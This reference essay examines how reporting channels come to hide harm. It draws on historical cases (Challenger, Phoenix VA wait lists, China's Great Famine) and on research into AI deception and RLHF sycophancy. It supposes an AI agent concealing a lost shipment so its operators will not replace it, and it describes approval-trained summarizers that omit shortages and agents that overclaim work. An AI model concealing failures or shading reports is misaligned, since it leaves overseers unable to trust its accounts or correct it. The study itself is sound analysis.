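# Incentive-driven distortion and deliberate concealment: how those who pass on information hide harm

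## What does it mean for a reporting channel to be captured?

A reporting channel is the whole path by which news of harm reaches someone who could act on it. The principal is the person or organization that relies on the report to act, such as a ministry, a manager, or a software user. The mediator is whoever or whatever stands between the events and the principal and decides what to pass on. Mediators used to be people, but they now include AI systems that summarize documents, or that carry out a task and then report how it went.

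Suppose a district officer reports food stocks to a ministry in the capital. Every month he weighs the grain in the district's stores, estimates how much people will eat before the next harvest, and sends a figure. The ministry cannot see the stores, so it sends its reserve grain wherever the figures look low. The officer is the mediator and the ministry is the principal. The channel includes everyone who handles the figure on its way, from the village clerk who counts sacks to the secretary who shortens the officer's letter to one line for the minister. If the stores run low and that line still reads "adequate", people go hungry even though the ministry has grain it could send them.

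A reporting channel is captured when it no longer carries news of harm because rewards or interests shape what it reports. If a flood washes out the road that reports travel on, the ministry also stops hearing about harm, but the channel is broken rather than captured. One way to tell the difference, at least in principle, is to guarantee the reporting officer his post and pay whatever figure he sends. Bad news should then begin to arrive, perhaps slowly, if the channel was captured, but not if the road is still out.

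The definition deliberately leaves out the officer's intent, because the main question about captured channels is whether news of harm stops only when somebody works to stop it, or whether ordinary rewards for pleasing reports are enough. If "captured" already meant "captured by someone who wants to hide things", the definition would settle that question and no case could bear on it. But defining capture by its effect puts an intimidated clerk and a thief in the same category, and the two probably need different remedies, so another criterion is needed to separate them.

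### Three kinds of mediator

The oldest case is the subordinate who passes good news upward because he fears losing his job, or worse, if he reports bad news. Local officials did this in China's Great Famine, and an official could do it without wanting anyone to starve.

The newer case is an AI summarizer whose habits come from approval training, which reinforces outputs that human raters or automated graders score highly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces several answers to the same request and people mark the ones they prefer. A second model is trained on those marks to predict how people would rate any new answer. The language model then generates many more answers, the second model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This procedure checks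 answers against the facts only to the extent that a rater does. A rater who has not read the forty letters behind a one-page summary can score only qualities of the page itself, such as clarity, confidence and tone. This often leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear.

Suppose the minister's secretary gives such a system forty district letters and asks for a one-page summary. According to three of the letters, stocks are less than half of what the district needs, but the summary describes stocks as broadly adequate.

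An AI system can also conceal harm on purpose. For example, an agent that manages grain shipments might lose one and leave the loss out of its report because the operators would take the job away from it if they knew. This is deliberate concealment, which means withholding or falsifying information so that the principal won't find out. Incentive-driven distortion, by contrast, is misreporting that arises because pleasing reports earn rewards, whether or not the mediator knows it is misreporting.

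### Knowledge, purpose, evasion

Three tests separate these cases:

- **Knowledge.** Does the mediator hold information that contradicts its report?
- **Purpose.** Does it report as it does in order to produce a false belief?
- **Evasion.** Does it change its behaviour to defeat checks? A mediator that does is an adversarial mediator.

The grouping is this reference's own and not a standard taxonomy, though each test has relatives in the literature.

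Purpose is hard to establish from output alone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, illustrates this with a machine whose output depends on two coin flips. One determines whether the output states that the machine will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it states that the machine will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output is that the machine will trade and will not admit it, which reads like a planned cover-up even though nothing in the machine selected the silence for its effect on anyone.

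The preprint's remedy begins by comparing two kinds of false report. A trading system that used the tip gains by denying it, but one that did not use the tip gains nothing by falsely confessing. Random unreliability should produce both kinds, so if the false reports are mostly the ones that benefit the system, that is evidence of more than unreliability. This comparison rules out random error, as in the example of the coins, but it does not settle the officer's case, because his errors would all lean towards full granaries even if he merely wrote what his superiors liked to read.

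The same preprint offers a better, stronger condition, which is that the preference for the false answer must change with the advantage gained from misleading the recipient. For the officer, this means holding the reward fixed and changing what the ministry knows. Suppose he learns that the ministry has already weighed the grain, but still wants the high figure on file and will still promote him for it. He now has no reason to continue if he was writing to produce a false belief, but he will carry on as before if he was writing for the reward. Shkolnikov reports that in two families of openly available models, changing the recipient's information could shift a model's preference towards the deceptive answer, but adds that even this would not establish that the model originated the deception. The strategy might have come from its prompt or its training data.

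For present purposes that last worry can wait. The purpose test concerns what the report is for, wherever the aim came from.

### The officer in three versions

Say the district needs 1,000 tonnes to reach the next harvest and the stores hold 400. In every version the officer reports 1,000.

The frightened officer has weighed the grain, but his predecessor lost his post after reporting a shortage, so he reports the figure that keeps him safe. He would do so even if the minister knew it was false, as long as the minister still wanted it reported. If an inspector came to weigh the grain, the officer would hand over the keys and might be relieved.

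The incurious officer has not visited a granary in a year. The village clerks send him totals, and he copies them out. He has noticed that officers who query totals do not get promoted. He believes the figures because he has never had cause to doubt them.

The protective officer has weighed the grain too. He expects the ministry to replace him with someone harsher if it learns of a shortage, and he thinks he can buy the missing 600 tonnes privately before winter. He needs the ministry to believe his figure, so when an inspector announces a visit, he borrows sacks from the next district and stacks them by the door.

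| Officer | Knowledge | Purpose | Evasion | Wishes the district harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | yes | no | no | no |
| Incurious | no | no | no | no |
| Protective | yes | yes | yes | no |

In every case the channel is captured and the ministry sends nothing. A ministry that looked for ill will would clear everyone involved. It might also catch the wrong man, because malice is a poor guide to how hard a falsehood is to find. An officer who hated the district and wrote down a false figure out of spite, but took no further trouble, would be found out by the first inspector with a scale. The protective officer, who means well, might fool that inspector for years.

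The "no" under purpose for the frightened officer is the least certain entry in the table. Many subordinates are safe only while their superiors believe them, and for them the answer is yes. But for others it is no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses people in totalitarian states who repeat the official line, and such speakers arguably do not mean to communicate anything they believe is false.

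The approval-trained summarizer seems to belong in the same row as the frightened officer, although it isn't acting out of fear. The three alarming letters are in its input, so it has the contradicting information in the plainest sense. But nothing in the story requires the summary to be aimed at the minister's beliefs or shows the system adapting to an audit.

### Lying, deceiving, misleading

Philosophers have mostly defined these words as requiring intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. An omission is not a statement, so by this definition nobody lies by omission. The exception, which matters for official forms, is when people have agreed beforehand that silence counts as a statement. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a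 prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand when questioned. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. An empty box under "shortages" on a monthly return could likewise count as a statement that there were none.

Deceiving is broader than lying because it requires neither a statement nor a falsehood. Someone can deceive by staying silent, or with a palter, which is a true remark chosen to leave a false impression. For example, an officer might say "this year's harvest beat last year's" while knowing that weevils have since eaten half of it. On the traditional definition, though, deceiving still requires an intention to cause a false belief. Many philosophers reserve "mislead" for the broader class that includes unintended cases. On this usage, the summarizer misleads the minister but does not deceive him, unless someone can show an intention.

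There is also a dispute about whether the officer who sends no letter at all deceives anyone. Suppose someone hides a section of the newspaper so that a friend will not learn of an earthquake abroad. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted this as a negative kind of deception, because the friend has been kept from a true belief. Others reply that the friend is ignorant, which differs from being mistaken. Chisholm and Feehan also dropped the requirement of intention. On their definition, a person deceives someone by causing or allowing them to acquire a false belief or to go without a true one. The summarizer then deceives the minister, but so does a postman who drops the letter in a ditch, so the definition is too loose to use here.

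Francis Ward and others proposed a widely used definition of deception for AI systems in 2023. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule restate it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). In their version, S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe it is true. They call this definition functional because, they say, it depends on observable behaviour and not on inner states. But the definition refers to S's intention and both parties' beliefs, so the label fits only if behaviour is enough to determine what a system intends and believes.

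Under this definition, S need not believe the proposition is false. Having no view is enough, so an officer who knows he never looked can still count as deceiving. S must intend to influence T's decision, but need not intend T to hold a false belief. If anything in approval training resembles aiming at a decision, it is aiming at the rater's decision to give a high score. The minister's decision about trucks comes later and was not part of the training. The definition therefore gives a stronger case that the summarizer deceived its raters than that it deceived the ministry.

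### Accounts that need no intent

Other writers on AI define deception without requiring intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts as deception any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads the receiver to act in ways that benefit the system, whether or not the behaviour reflects a mental state. Peter Park and others, whose definition Shkolnikov discusses, require only that a system systematically induce false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth, and they explicitly include sycophancy. Overclaiming, where an AI agent reports work that its own record shows it did not do, can also be defined without intent. The summarizer deceives under the Park definition, and also under the survey's if a high training score counts as a benefit to the system, which is not obvious.

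The precise versions of this idea come from the study of animal signals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus and eat the males that respond, and nobody supposes that they form intentions about what the males will believe. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out the influential account by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal; a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action; each gets a payoff. The information that a message $m$ carries about a state $q$ is

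$$I(m,q)=\log_2\frac{P(q\mid m)}{P(q)}$$

which is positive if the message makes the state more probable and negative if it makes it less so. A message carries misinformation when it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of one that is not actual. It is deceptive when, besides, senders send it systematically to their own benefit and to the receiver's cost, measured against what the receiver would have done knowing the truth. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) glosses "systematically" as a pattern of misinformation and not a single instance, which suits reporting channels well, since one false return is hardly a capture.

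If shortages come one year in five and the officer hides half of them, he reports "adequate" in 90% of years, and one in nine of those is a shortage year. In such a year, the message lowers the probability of the actual state from 20% to about 11%. The formula gives this a value of −0.85 bits, so the message is misinformation. If he hides every shortage, he reports "adequate" every year. The probability of a shortage given the message stays at 20%, so the message carries exactly zero information. Taken literally, the definition implies that the officer can deceive by hiding half of all shortages but not by hiding all of them.

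Zero information about harm is a fair formal picture of complete capture. A ministry that had worked out the officer's habit would learn nothing from his letters, but it would not be fooled by them either. A ministry that still reads "adequate" as it did under his honest predecessor is badly fooled. To measure that error, the formula has to use the ministry's own probability estimates instead of the real frequencies.

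Artiga and Paternotte raise different objections, arguing that some deceivers send no signal (a sea dragon that looks like seaweed) and that deception need not benefit the deceiver or harm the victim. On their view, deception requires a state whose function is to cause misinformation, and this function distinguishes it from error. *Deception as Mimicry*, a later defence of the functional theory, also criticizes game-theoretic models for depending on signals. The functional theory looks like an improvement here, because it is hard to call a shortage left out of a summary a signal.

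It also gives a sharper answer about the summarizer, if we treat approval training as a kind of selection and take a habit's function to be the effect it was selected for. If raters gave "broadly adequate" high marks because it persuaded them that things were fine, then the habit's function is to mislead readers, and the summarizer deceives. But if raters liked short, cheerful pages whatever they came to believe, the omission of shortages is a by-product and the summarizer does not deceive. Two systems could therefore print the same page and only one be deceiving, because their training histories differ.

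*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scale of animal deception from Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson. It runs from passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, through conditioned deception, which an animal learns because it is rewarded, to the tactical deception of some primates and crows. The summarizer is at most a conditioned deceiver. The paper focuses on detecting tactical deception, so a detector built for that purpose could work perfectly and still not flag the minister's one-page summary.

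### Indifference to truth

The summarizer is closer to what Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* calls a bullshitter than to a liar or someone making an honest mistake. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care what is true. Frankfurt calls this attitude an "indifference to how things really are" (quoted in Stokke and Fallis, *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, 2025). *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this idea to approval training and finds the indifference in the procedure itself, because the reward tracks satisfaction and "truth carries no gradient", meaning that no adjustment ever pushes the model towards it.

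In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had language models advise shoppers in a simulated marketplace, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Each shopper wanted a particular feature, and the model had information that the cheapest product had it, had information that the product lacked it, or had no information either way. For a model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, the rate of claiming that the product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked it, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information.

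Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs separately from its claims, using the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that training had weakened the link between the two. The model had apparently not become confused. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the absolute correlation between beliefs and claims, so 0 means that claims follow belief closely (or systematically invert it, as a consistent liar's would) and 1 means that they are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a system's reports less accurate than its information allows, at least in small models trained hard for satisfaction.

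Raters reward truth when they can see it, and after training the model still claimed the feature more often when the product had it (97.8%) than when it did not (67.9%). So the model was not completely indifferent to the truth, and "no gradient" is an overstatement.

The index also has the same limitation as the signalling formula. A mediator that reports "adequate" almost every time will have an index near 1, because claims that hardly vary can hardly correlate with anything. This is true both of a summarizer with no stake in what the minister believes and of the protective officer, who cares a great deal about the true figure and checks it every month to know how many sacks to borrow. One would therefore expect a high score from Frankfurt's bullshitter and also from a disciplined liar who only ever needs to tell one lie. To tell them apart, someone has to change what the reader already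 knows and see whether the report changes too.

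## How have subordinates hidden disasters they did not plan?

Most people hesitate to pass on bad news even when they gain nothing by staying silent. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, a name Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser took from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes their 1970 experiment, in which participants thought they were there to compare deodorants. Each participant overheard a message that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once because there was very good news for him or, in the other condition, very bad news. When Lester walked in, nine participants immediately gave him the full message if the news was good, but only two did if it was bad. Participants with bad news took longer, and more of them told him to phone home without mentioning what kind of news it was. Both groups felt equally responsible for telling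 him.

These counts are small, and nobody lied to Lester, who would have learned the truth when he phoned. In the experiment, some people with no stake in the news delayed it or were vague about it.

People may be reluctant to give bad news because they find it distressing to upset someone, or because they worry that the other person will think less of them. In 1986 Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give a test-taker his results. Participants who thought he could see them took much longer to give bad results than good ones, but those who thought he couldn't see them were equally quick with both. This suggests that people show reluctance mostly to influence how others see them. The worry is also realistic. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes 11 experiments by Leslie John and colleagues in which people thought less of messengers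 who plainly had no control over the news.

Anonymous reporting may not fully solve the problem, because fear of blame may not be the only reason people withhold bad news. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979) "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, and more of the cards with good news came back. A stranger who mails a found postcard has little reason to worry about looking bad, so some of the reluctance seems to come from the news itself. The difference appeared only for important messages, and not at all in Madrid.

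In a study of 165 participants, Dibble (2008, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*) had one person tell another the score on a phony test. People delayed longer when the score was low, whether the other person was a close friend or a stranger. They also questioned the test's validity, but only when the score was low. An official who forwards a shortage figure with a note that the clerk's scales are unreliable is doing much the same thing. In another experiment, with 114 participants, Dibble added a middling score and found that the delay grew steadily as scores fell. Some of the difference in delay between good and bad news may therefore come from eagerness to share good news.

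### Reporting to a superior

None of these participants depended on the listener for a promotion. In 1962, William Read studied people who did, in about fifty pairs of managers and their superiors at three companies. He asked both members of each pair how serious the subordinate's work problems were, and used their agreement to measure how accurately information had passed upward. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less accurately his superior understood those problems, though the link was weaker when the two trusted each other. The study was correlational, so it can't rule out that ambitious managers had bosses who listened less.

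Charles O'Reilly combined a laboratory experiment with a field survey in 1978. In the experiment, people who distrusted the recipient held back more information, especially if it reflected badly on themselves. The experiment put no real careers at risk, and the survey relied on questionnaires. But O'Reilly and his colleagues later went further, claiming that subordinates who don't trust a superior will suppress unfavourable information even when they know it would help the superior decide. Tourish and Robson quote this claim in *Critical upward feedback in organisations*.

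Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility in 1986. They distinguished four ways employees distort messages to their superiors: passing on only part of the message, summarizing it with a convenient emphasis, withholding useful parts, and actively changing it. According to The Decision Lab, employees distorted less when they trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor supportive, and more when they were unsure what their own job was. The survey relied on employees to report their own distortions, so it probably missed some, including any they hadn't noticed.

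Superiors may also fail to notice the distortion. Tourish and Robson surveyed 146 staff at a European health organization with 3,500 employees, and held interviews and focus groups. Staff gave senior managers little informal feedback, and what they gave was inaccurately positive. The managers thought they received more feedback than they did and would not consider that it might be distorted. One reason may be that criticism is memorable, so managers who hear very little of it can still feel they hear plenty. Tourish and Robson cite an earlier study in which managers recalled far more negative feedback than their subordinates recalled giving.

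Each office that a report passes through can soften it. If five offices each pass on bad news intact four times in five, and act independently, the news reaches the top intact only about a third of the time. But economists have a reason to expect extra offices to help bad news get through. A middle manager with several superiors above him can risk passing on doubtful items, because somebody else will check them.

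Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested this with about 10,000 assessments of innovation proposals at a large consumer goods company. In some cases, managers passed fewer ideas upward the steeper the hierarchy around them. In a follow-up laboratory study, fear of criticism played only a minor part. People held an idea back more because they believed that passing it on would give them no real control over what happened to it. Few people lose their jobs for suggesting a new product, so fear may matter more in the cases below, which involve reports of harm. But the finding suggests that an official may also fail to report a shortage because he expects nobody to act on it.

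### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how engineers handled evidence of damage to the shuttle's booster seals. After each flight with damage, they analysed it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, reported this through the proper procedures and approved the next flight. They then came to expect that level of damage, so somewhat worse damage on a later flight looked like a small departure. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Warnings could weaken over several years even though the author of each report believed it was true.

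On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such low temperatures. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and withdrew the advice, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. In Vaughan's account, people at both organizations followed the rules as they understood them, and the Marshall managers thought they had settled a technical question at the right level. The presidential commission that investigated the accident was harsher, criticizing a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

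The knowledge test is hard to apply here. The engineers suspected that cold made the seals dangerous but couldn't prove it to their managers' satisfaction, and the managers heard the objection but did not believe it. If Vaughan is right, nobody tried to deceive the launch officials or defeat a check, so the tests for purpose and evasion are not met. Purpose is more plausible on the commission's view, because containing a problem can mean preferring that others don't hear of it.

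After the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman asked engineers how likely an engine was to fail, and they put it between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. The Decision Lab suggests that each level of the hierarchy had probably made the estimate a little rosier. That is possible, but nobody traced an estimate up the hierarchy, and the managers might have started from the reliability they needed the shuttle to have. The engineers' readiness to give Feynman their figure when he asked is more informative, because one wouldn't expect it if they had been guarding a secret.

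### The Phoenix waiting lists

At the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, staff entered false figures. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had a target of 14 days for appointments, and recorded waiting times counted towards managers' performance reviews. There weren't enough appointments to meet the target. Clerks sometimes got round this by finding the first free slot, perhaps three months away, and entering that date as the one the patient had wanted. The computer then recorded a wait of zero days.

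The department's inspector general examined a sample of 226 patients in 2014. Phoenix had reported that they waited 24 days on average for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115 days. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic list. The inspector general could not conclusively establish that the delays had caused deaths, so the proven harm is late care, and the false figures hid the extent of the delays.

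A clerk who offers a patient a date in June and records that the patient asked for June knows the record is wrong. The purpose test is harder to apply. If everyone at headquarters had known about the 115 days but still judged the hospital by the recorded figure, the clerk would have had the same reason to enter zero, which makes him resemble the frightened officer. A manager who hopes to be praised for short waits is different, because the praise would probably stop once headquarters learned the truth.

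Staff in at least some hospitals also found ways around the rules. In 2010 a senior official in the department had circulated a list of scheduling tricks, told hospitals to stop using them, and warned that staff might already have invented new ones. But these evasions were shallow, and a comparison with individual patients' records exposed them.

### The race to inflate harvests

China's Great Famine of 1959–61 killed between 16 and 30 million people. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize the country rapidly and combine its farms into large communes. In a preliminary draft, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue that false reports from local officials kept the central government from seeing the famine until millions had died.

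Before the campaign began, officials had learned which reports were welcome. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had argued for a slower pace, and Mao pressed them into publicly confessing their error. The cautious party leader of Henan province lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter of Mao, rose to the Politburo.

In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places claimed higher yields within days, and by September a report from Qinghai claimed more than four times the Henan figure. The record claimed for rice rose from 3,275 jin per mu in July to 60,437 in September, or about 45 kilograms per square metre. Officials called these claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

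The totals that provinces sent to Beijing were less exaggerated, but all 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their 1958 output. Shandong reported roughly four tonnes for every tonne it harvested, an exaggeration of about 308%. Sichuan, the most populous province, reported double its real harvest. Jilin was the most accurate, overstating its harvest by 13.4%. The province specialized in heavy industry, so its leaders perhaps had less to gain from claiming a huge harvest.

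Leaders in Beijing did not believe all of this. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, sent Mao an estimate that allowed for local exaggeration. He put the harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. Tan knew to discount the reports, but he had no independent figure to show how much to subtract, and even his guaranteed minimum was nearly double the recalculated figure.

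### How false surpluses took real grain

The state was the only legal buyer of grain. It set each province's quota from projected output, which depended heavily on the previous year's figures, and made meeting the quota a key political task for local officials. Peasants were supposed to keep enough grain to eat and sow, but some officials took part of that too. If a province reports twice its real harvest and must hand over a quarter of the reported amount, it loses half of what it grew. An official who had reported a record crop also could not easily report a shortage a few months later without admitting he had lied.

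In 1959 the harvest fell by 15%, but the state took more grain than the year before (Fan and colleagues give the increase as both 10% and 14.5%). China's net grain exports that year were 4.16 million tonnes, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. Meanwhile, Mao and other leaders were worrying about what to do with surplus grain. Mao had proposed in 1958 that farmers sow less land so that the soil could recover, and the area under grain fell from 128 million hectares that year to 116 million the next. Over 23 million rural workers moved to the cities in 1959 and 1960. The false reports therefore reduced later harvests as well as emptying the granaries.

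Fan and colleagues estimate about one million deaths in 1958, 4.08 million in 1959 and 10.12 million in 1960. Grain exports continued in 1960 at about 2.7 million tonnes, and state granaries held 16.5 million tonnes. The central government began nationwide relief only in 1961, roughly two years after the famine had spread across the country. It cut procurement, sent millions of workers back to their villages and raised grain imports from 66,300 tonnes to 5.81 million. Deaths fell to about two million that year, although villages kept less grain per head, on average, than in any of the previous three years. Relief is a plausible reason for the fall, but deaths may also have fallen because many of the weakest people had already died.

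Little other news could reach Beijing. The state had closed private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal scarcity. Newspapers were busy reporting "sputniks", as claims of record harvests were called. The national statistical bureau relied on local bureaus, which answered to the same officials whose results they measured. Its director, Xue Muqiao, later recalled advising provincial statisticians to report whatever figures would please their leaders but keep the true ones in case the central government asked. The statisticians knew the truth and were ready to hand it over, but nobody with the authority to ask for it did so.

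A few officials did report grain shortages in 1959. Beijing was concerned and told them to find a solution themselves. Several months later they reported that the problem was under control, although the famine in their areas had got worse. Also in 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a letter that criticized the campaign and the false yields but did not mention famine. Mao purged him. Local officials saw this and continued to report high yields.

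### What the provinces knew

Fan and colleagues infer what officials knew in 1959 from what they did with the grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and provincial officials decided how much of the procured grain to sell back to hungry villages. After a reform in 1958, the central government had little information about the amounts sold back. If Beijing knew where people were starving, it should have taken less from those provinces, and if provincial officials knew, they should have sold more back.

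Using provincial data for 1954 to 1966, Fan and colleagues found that Beijing did not systematically take less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. By 1959 or even earlier, however, provincial officials were selling more grain back where the famine was worse. The result held for four measures of severity, including deaths of young children that mothers reported in a 1988 survey, when officials had long had no reason to falsify them. This implies that many provincial leaders knew about the famine and quietly tried to relieve it, but did not tell the people who controlled the largest grain stocks.

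The same method can also show ignorance. In a study of the US housing bubble that Fan and colleagues cite, most employees in Wall Street's mortgage securitization business were buying homes for themselves at the peak. People who had been hiding a coming crash from their superiors would have sold, so these employees look more like the incurious officer, who believes his figures.

The inference about Beijing is less secure than the one about the provinces, because leaders who knew about the deaths and accepted them could have moved grain in the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were Mao's power base, that he knew famines had brought down dynasties, and that he reversed most of his policies in 1961. The cut in sown land is better evidence than these arguments, which are mainly about his motives. Even a leader who cared only about industry would want enough grain to feed the factory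 workers, and would be unlikely to reduce planting in a year of failing harvests. But some warnings had reached Beijing, and its leaders knew that reported yields were inflated, so it is safer to say that they badly underestimated the famine than that they had no idea of it.

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that the lack of a free press left the government misled by its own propaganda and by rosy reports from officials competing for credit. As the famine neared its peak, he writes, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

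### A famine without lies

Meng, Qian and Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010, revised 2015), explain much of the same disaster without assuming that anyone lied. They estimate that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed for subsistence, and that every province produced enough to keep its people alive. They also find that more people died in regions that grew more food per head, the reverse of what usually happens. The same relationship appears in county-level data based on birth cohort sizes in the 1990 census and on climate and soil, which officials in 1959 could not have falsified.

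They attribute this to inflexible procurement. Collecting new information across such a large country was slow and costly, so the government based quotas on past production. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. Region A grows 225 tonnes in a normal year and region B grows 150. One year in five, both harvests fall by a fifth. Average production is 216 tonnes in A and 144 in B, or 360 in total, so a government that wants to treat everyone equally plans for each of the three places to have 120 tonnes. It therefore takes 96 tonnes from A and 24 from B every year and sends them to the city.

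In a bad year, region A grows 180 tonnes and keeps 84, while region B grows 120 and keeps 96. Both go hungry, and A has less to eat even though it grew more. Yet the total harvest of 300 tonnes would be exactly enough for all three if the government could adjust its quotas in time.

Lies make this much worse. Suppose officials in both regions overstate every harvest by 20%, a small exaggeration compared with those of most provinces in 1958, and the government believes them. It then plans for 144 tonnes from each region and raises the quotas accordingly.

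| Tonnes (each place needs 100) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a bad year | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Food left, honest reports | 84 | 96 | 120 |
| Food left, reports 20% too high | 65 | 91 | 144 |

In a normal year, though, the same lies leave A with 110 tonnes and B with 121. Nobody starves, so nothing prompts anyone to question the figures until the harvest fails.

The higher death rates in productive regions therefore do not by themselves show that officials lied, because honest reports combined with fixed quotas can produce them too. In that case, the problem is less that officials distort reports than that news of the bad harvest arrives too late or the government cannot respond to it, so paying officials to be frank would not help much.

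Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible before. After severe floods in 1954, procurement in Hubei fell from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million, and the province received grain from elsewhere. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose harvests fell tended to face lower quotas. In 1959 the relationship was, if anything, reversed. Fixed quotas can't by themselves explain why procurement rose in 1959, or why the government chose to sow less. This is good evidence that inflated figures caused harm that rigid planning alone would not have, although Mao's industrial ambitions could account for some of the rise in procurement.

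Meng and colleagues count officials' lack of any incentive to report truthfully among the reasons Beijing struggled to collect information, and they accept that misreporting could have made the famine more severe. This evidence doesn't establish how many of the deaths resulted from false reports and how many would have happened anyway under the quota system.

### Xinyang

In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Officials there had seized grain to meet impossible quotas and brutally punished peasants who resisted. When mass starvation followed, they stopped refugees from leaving. The journalist Yang Jisheng describes in *Tombstone* (2008) how they also had post offices hold back more than 12,000 letters to the outside.

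These officials pass all three tests. They knew that people were starving. They needed their superiors not to know, because blocking roads and intercepting letters would have been pointless if Beijing had already heard. They also cut off the channels others might have used to contradict them. Officials elsewhere did something milder by staging tours for visiting leaders, much as the protective officer borrows sacks before an inspection.

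Yet nothing suggests that the leaders of Xinyang set out to cause a famine, or that they exaggerated their 1958 harvests to hide one, since there was no famine at that point. The exaggeration won them favour, but the quotas that followed took food people needed, and the leaders then had deaths to conceal. An official could move from distortion to deliberate concealment with the same aim throughout, which was to keep his post.

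The news from Xinyang reached Mao only in late October 1960. He asked his colleagues to tour the country and find out what was happening. He also sent his bodyguards to their home villages to report what they saw, perhaps because he no longer trusted his colleagues to tell him. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent weeks in his home province of Hunan and came back convinced that the harvest figures were false and the famine was widespread.

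## Can a reader who knows the incentives see through the silence?

Leaders in Beijing knew that officials won favour by reporting large harvests, so in principle they could have taken the absence of bad news as a sign of trouble. This is a serious objection to the idea that a channel can be captured without an adversary. If a ministry knows that officers suffer for reporting shortages, it should assume a shortage wherever an officer stays silent. The officer would then gain nothing by staying silent and might as well report, so news of harm would get through, and only someone actively working to fool the ministry could stop it.

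Economists have turned this argument into a theorem, and have since worked out what it depends on.

### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. The seller can't lie about how many apples a box holds, but he can leave it unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least six". Buyers know that the box has room for 100 and that the seller has counted. If an unlabelled box held even three apples, the seller could have said so and charged more, so buyers conclude that it is empty. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number, even when it is low.

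The officers' case works the same way. Each district's condition has a score from 0 (famine) to 1 (full granaries), with every score equally likely. Each officer knows his score and wants the ministry's estimate of it to be as high as possible. He can prove the score or stay silent. If the ministry starts by assuming that silent districts are average, at 0.5, every officer above 0.5 gains by speaking, which leaves silent districts with an average of 0.25. Once the ministry realizes this, officers between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by speaking too, and the average falls to 0.125. After ten rounds of this process, which economists call unravelling, only officers with scores below 0.001 are still silent.

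In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves the result without going through the rounds. A sender can always reveal exactly what he knows, so he will never choose a report that leaves the reader with an estimate below the truth. A rational reader's estimates are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either, and nobody gains by hiding anything. Milgrom calls the reader's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the reader assumes that any withheld information is very unfavourable.

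The proof assumes that proving a score takes no money or effort, that the reader has time to read everything, that the reader knows the sender is informed, and that nobody can lie. If the result held everywhere, a ministry would only need to punish false figures, because readers would draw the right conclusion from missing ones.

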